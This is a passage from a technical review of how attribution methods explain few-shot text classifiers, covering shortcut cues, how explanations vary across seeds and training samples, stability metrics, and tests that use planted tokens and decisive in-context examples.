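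Function words can also be relevant. "Not" and "no" clearly matter for sentiment, and on some tasks function words are strong cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested current language models on new sentence pairs, some in the style of MNLI and others without its best-known cues. Deleting the nouns hurt the models less on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, removing words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way did worse on the MNLI-style pairs. A highlighted "never" may thus faithfully reflect a cue the model uses, even if that cue is a quirk of the dataset.

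### Changes label by label

Chen and colleagues also measured how far each label's list moved from its starting point in the untrained model. They rescaled the scores into a distribution over the vocabulary and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. For BERT on IMDB, the divergence with nine training reviews was 2.26 for the negative label and 0.45 for the positive one. With about 200 reviews, it was 1.21 for the negative label and 1.60 for the positive one. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model first adjusts its behavior on the labels it had neglected.

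The IMDB figures are weak support for this. Untrained BERT labeled only about 1.5% of reviews negative, so the starting word list for that label probably came from around 15 of the 1,000 reviews. It contained odd words like "capitalism" and "lynch", which a single review could have put there. Any later list will differ a lot from a list based on so few reviews. This may also be why the divergence for the negative label fell as training data increased, when a measure of how far the model has moved would be expected to rise.

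The question pairs are better evidence because untrained BERT's prediction bias there corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40, so both starting lists came from plenty of texts. With about 36 training pairs, the less frequent label still changed more (0.67 against 0.32). However, all of these figures depend on rescaling local mutual information into probabilities, and the paper does not explain how the rescaling handles negative values.

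### Overlap between two sentences

For sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues suspected that models predict "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, when the two sentences share many words. They compared the highlighted words with the word statistics of the training examples. For BERT's entailment label on SNLI, the divergence between the two fell from 0.70 with about 55 training pairs to 0.14 with about 5,500, while for the other two labels it ended at around 0.5. They read this as confirmation.

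The lists of top words cannot show whether a model relies on overlap between the two sentences in a pair, because they count words individually. With about 2,700 training pairs, the top words for entailment included "and", "is", "man" and "there". A model might produce such a list whether or not it relied on overlap.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested for reliance on the overlap cue without using attribution scores. They trained RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per label, then tested it on sentence pairs in which the cue leads to the wrong answer. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" contains every word of "The scientist resigned" but does not imply it. They used HANS to test models trained on MNLI, PAWS for QQP and the Scramble Test for SNLI.

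| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt-based, 512 per label, weights held near their starting values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| New classification layer, 512 per label | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

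(QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, the rest are accuracies, all in percent.)

Training greatly improved results on ordinary pairs but worsened them on the challenge sets. On the part of HANS that tests overlap most directly, median accuracy fell below 10% for pairs where the overlap cue is wrong and reached 100% where it is right, a gap that a model ignoring the cue would not show. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference, so Utama and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of examples rather than the length of training.

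The paper also emphasizes that the untrained model did better on HANS than on MNLI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because HANS has two possible answers and MNLI has three, so guessing scores higher on HANS. The untrained model was about 13 points above guessing on HANS and 18 on MNLI. The decline after training is stronger evidence.

Adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values is a partial remedy, as the third row of the table shows. It recovered 5 to 8 points on the challenge sets and lowered scores on ordinary pairs by less than 2 points.

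Larger models may not have the same problem. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues fine-tuned decoders with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 2 to 128 examples. More examples helped the smallest models on ordinary pairs but not on HANS, as Utama and colleagues had found. The larger models improved on both. However, many of these results depend on using HANS to choose the best point in training. When they chose that point by accuracy on ordinary pairs, only the largest models did well on HANS.

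More data therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. On film reviews, the highlighted words changed from irrelevant ones to "bad" and "great", while on sentence pairs the model relied more on overlap. This is probably because accidental cues have two sources. Some arise by chance in a tiny sample, like four positive reviews that all say "movie", and more reviews will correct them. Others run through the whole dataset, so more examples reinforce them. These cues need not be common. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews as artificial cues, and names in just 0.1% of the training set noticeably affected predictions.

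### The circularity of judging a model by its scores

Chen and colleagues chose Shapley Value Sampling because it did best in a removal test. Removing the ten highest-scoring words one after another lowered the probability of BERT's predicted label on IMDB by an average of 0.41, compared with at most 0.09 for any other method. But they ran this test only on models trained with 1% of the data, or about 200 reviews, and then used the scores to judge a model trained on nine reviews.

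If the highest-scoring words for the model trained on nine reviews are irrelevant to sentiment, either the model relies on irrelevant words or the scores are wrong. Calling the model "pathological" is circular because it assumes the scores are right, and nobody checked them at that training size.

Highlighted words could be misleading because of sampling error. A barely trained model may respond so weakly to any single word that the sampling error in its Shapley scores exceeds most of the true scores. The ten "most important" words of a 250-token review would then be close to a random selection, which in English text consists largely of words like "the" and "of", so the model would appear to rely on stop words. Recomputing the scores with new random orders would reveal this problem, because the top words would change even though the model had not.

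Even with random labels, Kamp and colleagues found that the top-scoring tokens were distributed non-randomly for every combination of model, method and dataset. On sequences made up only of periods and commas, Integrated Gradients scored periods higher than commas in ModernBERT, although neither mark had any connection with the labels. Kamp and colleagues also trained models to detect statements about causes, which they did almost perfectly. For texts without such statements, the methods highlighted more function words and punctuation. The top-scoring tokens can therefore be mostly function words even when a model works well, if one of its labels marks the absence of something.

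### Editing the suspect words

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher needs evidence that does not depend on the attribution scores, such as how the model's predictions change when "movie" is replaced with "film" in many reviews. The highlighted words can suggest which words to test this way.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated a version of this. A language model proposes cues and writes a small program to detect each one. The system keeps cues that correlate with a label in the training data, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often for texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. Finally, one language model rewrites texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label, a second one checks the rewrites, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability falls. Humans checked 100 rewritten texts and found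 that 94 had kept their correct label.

For classifiers trained on MNLI, testing confirmed nine of ten suspected cues on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. One cue raised the odds of its label about tenfold in the training data, yet neither model relied on it, which shows that a model may ignore a cue even when it is strongly associated with a label. On sentiment, none of the 13 suspected words that the system could test mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are what the task is about, and a rewritten review still expresses the same opinion in other words.

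These classifiers had full training sets, and the search for correlations used 5,000 labeled examples. Someone with only nine labeled reviews could not repeat that search, but could start from the nine-review model's list of negative words. A fair comparison would make the same number of replacements among equally common words that are not on the list. If both sets of edits had the same effect, the list would be a poor guide to what the model uses.

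Replacing words is safer than deleting them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that deletions push models towards a single answer. When they deleted all nouns from MNLI pairs, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs, up from 38%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 87%, up from 52%. They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the altered texts, which also requires no labels. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance performance without nouns, compared with 22% before.

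Researchers do not yet seem to have combined these steps for models trained on a handful of examples. The closest recent work, *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), uses Integrated Gradients to compute attribution scores for a model's neurons from a small set of fine-tuning examples, then removes neurons that seem to serve dataset-specific shortcuts. Removing them is also a kind of test, because performance on other data should improve if they do serve such shortcuts.

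Attribution scores may be unnecessary when the user already suspects a particular cue. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) used ten labeled examples of unfamiliar data to try to predict which of two models would do better on that data. On three artificial tasks in which "the" was a misleading cue, comparing accuracy on the ten examples picked the better model 90 to 95% of the time. Measures based on LIME scores were right 93 to 95% of the time, and those based on Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than accuracy.

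Writing ten negative reviews that contain "movie" is an easy and fairly reliable way to test whether a model relies on that word, but only for someone who already suspects it. Attribution scores would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they can do this is discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues and found that attribution methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, and sometimes pointed to cues that the model did not use.

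## Retraining the same model: how much the explanation changes

A second model fine-tuned on the same eight reviews may be just as accurate but rely on different words, so a cue such as "movie" may be an accident of a single training run.

### Three sources of variation

Two explanations of the same text can differ for three reasons:

- *The random seed* fixes the random choices in training. For an encoder with a new classification layer, these are the layer's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.
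- *The sample of training examples* is the particular eight or thirty texts that someone happened to label.
- *The attribution method's own sampling* can change the scores even when the model stays the same, as with Shapley Value Sampling.

Some models avoid one or more of these sources of randomness. A prompt-based encoder has no new layer, so the seed controls only dropout and the order of the training examples. In-context learning has no training step, so the only remaining sources are the choice and order of the examples in the prompt. For logistic regression, the seed has a negligible effect once the training set is fixed, according to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025).

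Differences between the explanations of retrained models can come from the attribution method rather than from training. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP ten times on the same fine-tuned BERT and compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens in each film review. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Their results imply that for at least half of the reviews, the median overlap between two runs was no more than 38%, compared with about 14% for two random selections. It is therefore worth running the attribution method twice on one model before comparing models.

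### Different seeds, same training examples

The first evidence on how random seeds affect explanations came from older types of network. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained CNNs and BiLSTMs ten times on each dataset, changing only the seed. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They mostly used attention weights as explanations but saw similar instability with gradients and LIME.

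Retraining also changes the explanations of transformers. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained four pre-trained encoders on each of four datasets twice, with different starting weights for the new layers. They compared explanations only for the test texts that both versions labelled the same, which were 88 to 98% of the total. For example, both versions of BERT labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive. The top six tokens for one version included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and those for the other included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". The two sets shared only "at" and "yarn", or 2 of their 10 distinct tokens.

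The table shows the average overlap for the top quarter of tokens, in percent. The last column compares a trained model with a copy whose new layers had random weights.

| Attribution method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68 | 69 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For plain gradients, retraining changed the explanation about as much as undoing the training of the new layers. Most of the agreement between two trained models must therefore come from the text and the pre-trained encoder rather than from what the models learned about the task. Only SHAP clearly distinguished trained models from untrained ones. Its 65% overlap between two models is higher than the overlap between two runs on a single model in *More Than Words*, perhaps because the software used the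 same random draws for both models. The experiment may understate the effect of the seed, because training changed at most the last two layers of each encoder.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, used far more seeds. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder, 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to tell opinion from news. To rule out differences in quality, they selected 100 models with accuracies between 95.0 and 95.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on their 1,000 test articles. They explained only texts to which the models gave the same label, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works back from the model's output and divides the relevance at each layer among the units that fed into it.

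The explanations from different models had a correlation of only 0.13 for one short news text and 0.38 for another. Three models all correctly classified a passage about a parliamentary motion, but the explanations for two of them mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for the third highlighted nouns for political actors, such as "gouvernement". A reader who saw only one of these explanations would get a very different idea of how the classifier works depending on which one it was.

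This problem is worse for users with few labels, because they have less evidence for choosing between models. With only 20 labeled test texts, the significance test that Bogaert and colleagues used can't distinguish a model that gets 14 right from one that gets 17 right. More models then count as equally good, and the user has no basis for preferring one model's explanations.

### Measuring stability

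For their later work, the UCLouvain group needed a single number to compare tasks. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend correlation for this purpose, and box plots of each word's scores for examining an individual model. Their measure correlates each model's explanation of a text with the mean of the other models' explanations, then averages the results:

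stability = (1/*m*) × Σ corr(*eᵢ*, mean of all *eⱼ* with *j* ≠ *i*), summing over the *m* models

Here *eᵢ* is the list of word scores from model *i*. Suppose three models give these scores (the figures are invented):

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gorgeous | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| witty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The mean of B and C is 0, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.35, and its correlation with A is 0.37. The correlation of B with the mean of A and C is also 0.37, while that of C with the mean of A and B is −0.21. The stability is the average of these three correlations, 0.18. This low average doesn't show that A and B agree closely, with a correlation of 0.9, so the individual explanations are worth looking at too.

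Stability values also look better than correlations between pairs of models, because averaging removes some of the noise. If every pair has the same correlation *r* and there are many models, stability is about √*r*, so a stability of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models. The French texts' correlations of 0.13 and 0.38 would become stabilities of roughly 0.35 and 0.61.

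Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) applied this measure to several tasks in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 models with different seeds. They compared only models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and only on texts that all of these models labeled the same way.

The first experiment used an artificial task with a known answer. The training data were 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, which differed only in whether a sentence contained the name "John" or "James". All 100 selected models reached 100% accuracy. Their explanations were almost perfectly stable, and only the name received high relevance. Stability was slightly lower when the words of every sentence were in random order. Variation between seeds is evidently not inevitable, at least when a single word determines the label and there are thousands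 of training examples.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still learned the task perfectly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7. Texts in that class contain no word that an attribution method could correctly highlight. Purely random scores would have a stability near 0, but relevance tended to be higher at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Explanations from different seeds can therefore agree fairly well on words that have nothing to do with the label, which makes stability weak evidence of faithfulness.

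Their last comparison used two real tasks. One was to distinguish astrophysics from number theory abstracts on arXiv, a site for research papers, and the other was to distinguish opinion from news in French. Stability differed more between these tasks than between classes or word orders. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the arXiv abstracts separates the classes more clearly, whereas recognizing opinion depends on relations between words. Accuracy was 99.8% on the abstracts and about 96% on the French texts, which fits this explanation. But the abstracts were also less than half as long on average, written in English, and classified by a different encoder, so the cause is uncertain.

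Both UCLouvain studies of seeds relied on LRP alone, and another method might rank the tasks differently. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that, of three networks that classify chest X-rays, one had the most stable explanations under one attribution method and another did under a closely related method.

### From 10,000 examples to ten

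The 2026 study, which had about 10,000 texts per task, found that two models can be equally accurate and agree on a text's label, yet have different explanations. This should also hold for models trained on ten texts, because training still involves the same random choices and fewer labels provide less evidence to correct their effects.

The stability values do not carry over, and it is unclear whether they would be higher or lower. One reason to expect less stability is that many different rules fit a tiny training set. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, calculate how often a feature with random values perfectly separates two classes of *n* examples each. The probability is 2(*n*!)²/(2*n*)!, which is 1 in 126 for five examples per class. Llama-2, the model they used, represents a text by 4,096 numbers, so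 about 33 of these would separate the classes by chance. With eight examples per class, the expected number is below one. Different seeds could lead a model to rely on different features that separate the ten examples by chance.

However, a model trained on ten examples goes through few updates and may stay close to its pre-trained state. Its explanations could then be very similar across seeds because none of the models has learned much, so high stability might be a bad sign with so few labels. The overlap between trained and untrained models shows that this is a real possibility.

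Selecting texts is another obstacle. A hundred models with 96% accuracy all give most texts the same label, but a hundred models with 65% accuracy may do so for very few, unless they all give every text the same label. A stability value based only on texts with unanimous predictions would then describe a small and unusual part of the test set, so it would make sense to also report how often the models' labels differ.

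### Thirty examples and a simple classifier

A user can eliminate seed variation by choosing a classifier whose training always reaches the same solution. In the French news study, Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives and negation words. Its explanations were identical every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. A different sample of articles could still have produced different explanations.

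Buckmann and Hill measured the effect of the sample directly. They put each text into a prompt that asks for its label, ran Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on it, and trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers in the final layer, leaving Llama-2 unchanged. For the explanations, they reduced the 4,096 numbers to the ten combinations that vary most across texts. With 30 labeled sentences from financial news, about ten for each of three labels, this classifier was on average as accurate as GPT-4 without any examples.

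Each word's erasure score was the change in the text's distance from the boundary between the labels when that word was deleted. The scores for each sentence were then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Neither the logistic regression nor the word deletion involves random choices, so differences between the models came from the sample of 30 sentences.

As a reference, they used the average explanation from many models trained on 200 sentences each. They split the error of a model trained on 30 into two parts:

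score from one model − reference score = spread + shift

- *Spread* is the score from one model minus the average score over all models trained on 30 sentences.
- *Shift* is that average minus the reference score.

Suppose "profit" has a reference score of 2.0, an average score of 1.9 over many models trained on 30 sentences, and a score of 1.6 in one model. The spread is −0.3 and the shift is −0.1, which add up to the total error of −0.4.

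In the actual data, the shift was also about a third of the spread. Models trained on 30 sentences were thus roughly right on average, and most of the error in any one explanation came from random variation between the models. The spread was small compared with the scores of the most important words, so Buckmann and Hill consider the explanations stable.

In principle, averaging scores over models trained on new samples would divide the spread by the square root of the number of models. Nine samples would cut it to a third, about the size of the shift. But nine samples of 30 require 270 labels, and anyone with that many would do better to train one model on all of them. A user with only 30 labels can still retrain several times, leaving out a few examples each time, and see which words' scores change. These training sets overlap heavily, so the changes will be smaller than the true spread.

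Buckmann and Hill also compared the scores with their own judgments of which words were positive or negative in 30 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.31 for single words. It rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole phrases or other grammatical units, so that the remaining text stayed grammatical. However, these explanations were less stable, with a spread about 30% larger and a shift 10% larger.

Scoring larger units of text can raise or lower stability, depending on the dataset. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues compared two BERT-type models trained from different starting weights, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. The median overlap was 5 to 22 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens on film reviews and medical abstracts, but 4 to 25 points lower on Wikipedia articles.

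Buckmann and Hill's results are the most encouraging evidence on stability with few labels, but they come from one dataset, and Buckmann and Hill annotated the 30 sentences themselves. Their classifier is also much simpler than a fine-tuned encoder. It can only reweight ten fixed combinations of numbers, whereas fine-tuning can change how the encoder represents every word. The three-to-one ratio of spread to shift may therefore not hold for fine-tuned models, and differences between random seeds would add further variation. None of the studies above fine-tuned a transformer on a handful of examples and compared the resulting explanations, although this experiment would take little compute.

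### Averaging over several models

If explanations vary from one model to another, one remedy is to train several models and average their scores. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried this with DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it to predict from the text of a school test question whether the question favors one group of students over another of equal ability. They had about 42,000 questions for the comparison between female and male students. The word scores from two seeds correlated at 0.66 or 0.60, depending on how the model expressed its prediction.

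To estimate the benefit of averaging, they used the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing:

reliability of the average of *k* models = *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between two models, and reliability is the expected correlation between this average and the average of *k* new models. With two models, the correlations of 0.66 and 0.60 give reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75.

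The reliability of a two-model average was between 0.61 and 0.75 for seven of the eight pairs of groups, but only 0.21 for Native American and white students. For that pair, the formula implies that the scores from two seeds had a correlation of about 0.12, and that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 23 models. This pair had by far the fewest questions, about 4,700, and the model explained only 4% of the variation in the outcome. Fewer Native American students had answered each question, which also made the labels noisier, so the number of questions alone cannot explain the low reliability. Still, the result suggests that explanations vary more between seeds when a model has barely learned its task.

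Even a perfectly reliable average may describe none of the models. Suppose half of the models rely on "gorgeous" and the other half on "movie". Deleting the word a model relies on lowers its predicted probability of the positive class by 0.6, and deleting the other word has no effect. Each word's average score is then 0.3, which suggests moderate reliance on both words, although no model behaves that way. Averaging over more models would make the average more precise but no more accurate as a description of any one model. In their study of French news, Bogaert and colleagues raised the possibility that explanations cluster in this way, but they did not test for it.

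However, the averaged explanation does describe a classifier that averages the models' probabilities. If deleting "movie" lowers half of the probabilities by 0.6 and leaves the rest unchanged, the combined probability falls by 0.3. The same is true of exact Shapley values because of the linearity axiom, but not of attention weights or explanations of log-probabilities. A user who wants to rely on the averaged explanation should therefore deploy the combined classifier. With only a few labels, training 20 small encoders takes little time, but every prediction requires running all 20.

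A user who deploys only one of the models needs that model's own explanation, however unusual it is. Comparing it with the other models' explanations shows whether a cue comes from the data or the seed. If "movie" scores highly in 18 of 20 models trained with different seeds, the cue probably comes from the eight reviews, and more varied reviews might remove it. If it scores highly only in the deployed model, switching to another seed may be enough.

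Madhyastha and Jain instead average the weights within a single training run. They keep a running average of the weights after every update and load it into the model at the end of each pass through the data. This produces a single model, so the explanation describes a model that a user can deploy. For CNNs, the method reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average and also made attention, gradients and LIME more consistent. They did not test it on transformers, and their smallest training set had about 5,000 texts. With eight reviews and a few dozen updates, the running average would include many weights from early in training, when the model has learned very little.

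## Tests with a known answer: which example in the prompt mattered

Explanations that stay the same after retraining can still be wrong. A more direct test is to build a task where the researcher knows which part of the input decides the answer, then check whether that part gets the highest score. The experiment with "John" and "James" was a simple case, because a single name decided the label.

### Planted words in the training data

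Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial cues in three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens and set each label according to those tokens. This made each training set 20% larger. They tried three kinds of cue:

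- *Single token*: one planted token determines the label.
- *Token in context*: the token determines the label only if another planted token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: the order of two planted tokens determines the label.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same experiments, gives an example of an ordered pair. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun movie" contains only one of the two tokens, so it keeps its positive label.

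Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models used the cues. Models trained with the planted texts correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts containing a cue, while models trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than guessing. Sarpong and Commey value this design because it shows what the model relies on, which human highlights alone cannot show.

The table shows precision for BERT, meaning the share of planted tokens that the method ranked at the top. Each range covers all nine combinations of dataset and cue.

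| Method | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, averaged with its sign | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, was clearly the best for BERT. Keeping the sign of the gradient made it perform very poorly, which is consistent with the advantage Atanasova and colleagues found for L2 norms. This ranking did not hold on an LSTM, where gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cues, while input times gradient found all of the single-token cues.

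With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as input times gradient in all nine cases. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after the input. Shrinking all the vectors towards zero then has no effect until they reach zero, so every point on the path ranks the tokens in the same order.

These models had full training sets, so the results may not hold for a model trained on eight reviews. Test texts for such a model would be easy to write, since the planted tokens determine the labels without annotation. Training the model is harder, because adding 20% to eight reviews means one or two planted texts, and BERT could hardly learn an ordered pair from so few. Adding hundreds would produce a model that has learned the planted cue and little else.

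### Ambiguous examples and one that settles the rule

With in-context learning, an attribution method can also score the labeled examples in the prompt. A user could find out, for instance, that one mislabeled review caused a wrong prediction. Zhou, Adel and colleagues put eight examples in Vicuna's prompt but scored only the words of the new text.

On a real task, nobody knows which example mattered. Several may be interchangeable, or the model may ignore them all. Ye and colleagues therefore designed artificial tasks in which all the examples but one fit two different rules. In their add-or-multiply task, a prompt might contain these examples:

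| Example | Rule A: add two letters | Rule B: double the letters |
|---|---|---|
| aa → aaaa | fits | fits |
| hh → hhhh | fits | fits |
| vvv → vvvvv | fits | does not fit |
| i → ? | answer: iii | answer: ii |

The first two examples fit both adding two letters and doubling, since two plus two equals two times two. The "vvv" example is decisive because its three letters become five, while doubling would give six. A model that has learned from it should answer "iii". In other prompts the decisive example is "vvv → vvvvvv", and the correct answer is "ii".

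Four other tasks work the same way. In linear-or-distinct, the examples leave open whether to output the letter in a certain position or the letter that differs from the rest. The other three ask for "True" or "False", and the ambiguity is between two features of a phrase or sentence:

- *Verb-object*: whether it contains "like" or names a city.
- *Tense-article*: whether the verb ends in "-ing" or the first word is "The".
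- *Pos-title*: whether it contains an adjective or has capitalized words like a title.

The sixth task, associative recall, is unambiguous. The prompt contains pairs such as "g → 3", and the model has to repeat the 3 when "g" appears again.

Ye and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 360 questions per task and prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. They scored each example by adding up the scores of its tokens, except for erasure, where they removed the whole example at once. A method succeeded if the decisive example had the highest score or, by a looser standard, one of the two highest. The looser standard allows for the possibility that a model might identify the rule by comparing the decisive example with another one. With ten examples, random choice succeeds 10% of the time by the strict standard and 20% by the looser one.

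Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on each task with 1,200 practice prompts, so that they would use the decisive example reliably, and then left out questions that a model still got wrong. Someone who puts ten labeled reviews into an ordinary model's prompt can't be sure that the model will use them reliably. The methods compared similarly on models without this fine-tuning, although their success rates on verb-object, tense-article and pos-title were fairly low.

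### Which methods found the decisive example

Erasure generally did best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks favor it, because they designed them to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Gradient norm was usually the best of the gradient methods, and it often beat a simple check that picks the example whose text most resembles the question and its answer. Integrated Gradients was the worst gradient method on all six tasks, and attention weights mostly failed.

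Ye and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did poorly because the path from an all-zero baseline to the real prompt passes through inputs that no longer describe the same task. The gradients at those inputs may therefore be unrelated to the rule. Padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, were an even worse baseline for Gemma-2-2B.

No method did well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title. For Gemma-2-2B, even erasure ranked the decisive example first only about half of the time. That is five times the rate of random choice, but too low for a user to rely on the top-ranked example.

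Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, which is a concern for applying them to current systems. But as the prompt for Gemma-2-2B grew from 10 to 100 examples, their success rates held steady or rose, even though the rate for random choice fell from 10% to 1%. Having fewer examples therefore doesn't seem to make the decisive one easier to find. The decisive example's position also mattered. On verb-object, for example, erasure and gradient norm did better when it came near the beginning.

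Ye and colleagues did not test Shapley methods or LIME, so their ranking does not cover Shapley Value Sampling, which had the best average results in the comparison across training sizes.

### Prior knowledge that no example can get credit for

Ye and colleagues wanted to know why erasure fails on tasks that nobody can solve without the decisive example. They removed that example and measured how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer. The table shows the results for four tasks, in percent. Rule A is the position rule for linear-or-distinct, the "-ing" rule for tense-article and the adjective rule for pos-title.

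| Task | Accuracy without the decisive example, rule A correct | Same, rule B correct | Erasure ranks the decisive example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0 | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5 | 65.5 | 92.2 |
| Tense-article | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Pos-title | 68.5 | 31.5 | 51.1 |

On linear-or-distinct, the model evidently prefers the position rule and applies it whenever the examples leave the choice open. Suppose the question is "o o o p" and the position rule picks the third letter. The answer is then "o" under the position rule and "p" under the other. The erasure score is the change in the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers (the probabilities here are invented):

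- If the position rule is correct, the model gives "o" 0.97 and "p" 0.02 with the decisive example, and 0.96 and 0.03 without it. The score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.
- If the other rule is correct, the model gives "p" 0.97 and "o" 0.02 with the decisive example, and 0.03 and 0.96 without it. The score is 0.95 − (−0.93) = 1.88.

Each rule is correct in half of the questions, so erasure can identify the decisive example in only about half of them. If it also succeeds by luck in a tenth of the rest, the total is 55%, close to the 56.0% in the table.

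This does not explain why erasure succeeded 92% of the time on add-or-multiply but 51% on pos-title, since the model's preferences were about equally strong on both. Perhaps the model had low confidence in its choices on add-or-multiply, so removing the decisive example reduced that confidence even when the answer stayed the same. On pos-title, it may have had high confidence in one rule on some questions and in the other rule on the rest. The accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this explanation or rule it out.

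Erasure may not be at fault here. If the model would have given the same answer without the decisive example, a score near zero is arguably faithful. Bastings and colleagues confirmed that their models depended on the planted tokens. Ye and colleagues know which example settles the rule for a reader with no preference, but not whether it affected the model's answer to a given question. A stricter test would keep only questions where removing that example changes the model's answer. Erasure would almost automatically do best on such a test, but the comparison between the other methods would be fairer.

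Shapley values would not solve the problem. Suppose any one of the ten examples is enough for the model to apply its preferred rule. Shapley values then give each example a tenth of the credit, whereas erasure gives each one zero. Neither set of scores shows that the model chose between the rules because of a preference stored in its weights, since attribution methods divide credit only among the parts of the input.

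A user can measure such preferences separately. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) does so with prompts in which two features, such as sentiment and topic, predict the label equally well. The researchers then test the model on sentences where the two features disagree, and its predictions show which one it uses. Simple changes to the prompt often steered the model towards the other feature. The test sentences need no labels, so the method is practical for someone with few examples.

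Prior knowledge can also override the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares a model's predictions from instructions alone with its predictions after examples whose labels are either correct or systematically swapped, and concludes that small language models cannot adopt the swapped labels. They seem to keep the pre-trained meanings of "positive" and "negative". An explanation that attributed such a model's predictions to the examples would be misleading, even if the examples looked sensible.

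Written reasoning can also hide an example's role. Ye and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B to solve add-or-multiply questions step by step, then computed attribution scores for the final answer. Erasure now ranked the decisive example first only 11.3% of the time, hardly better than chance, and gave 82% of the score to the reasoning. Once the model has written down the rule, it can produce the answer without the example. To measure the example's influence, a researcher would have to remove it before the model starts reasoning.

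### Other ways to score examples

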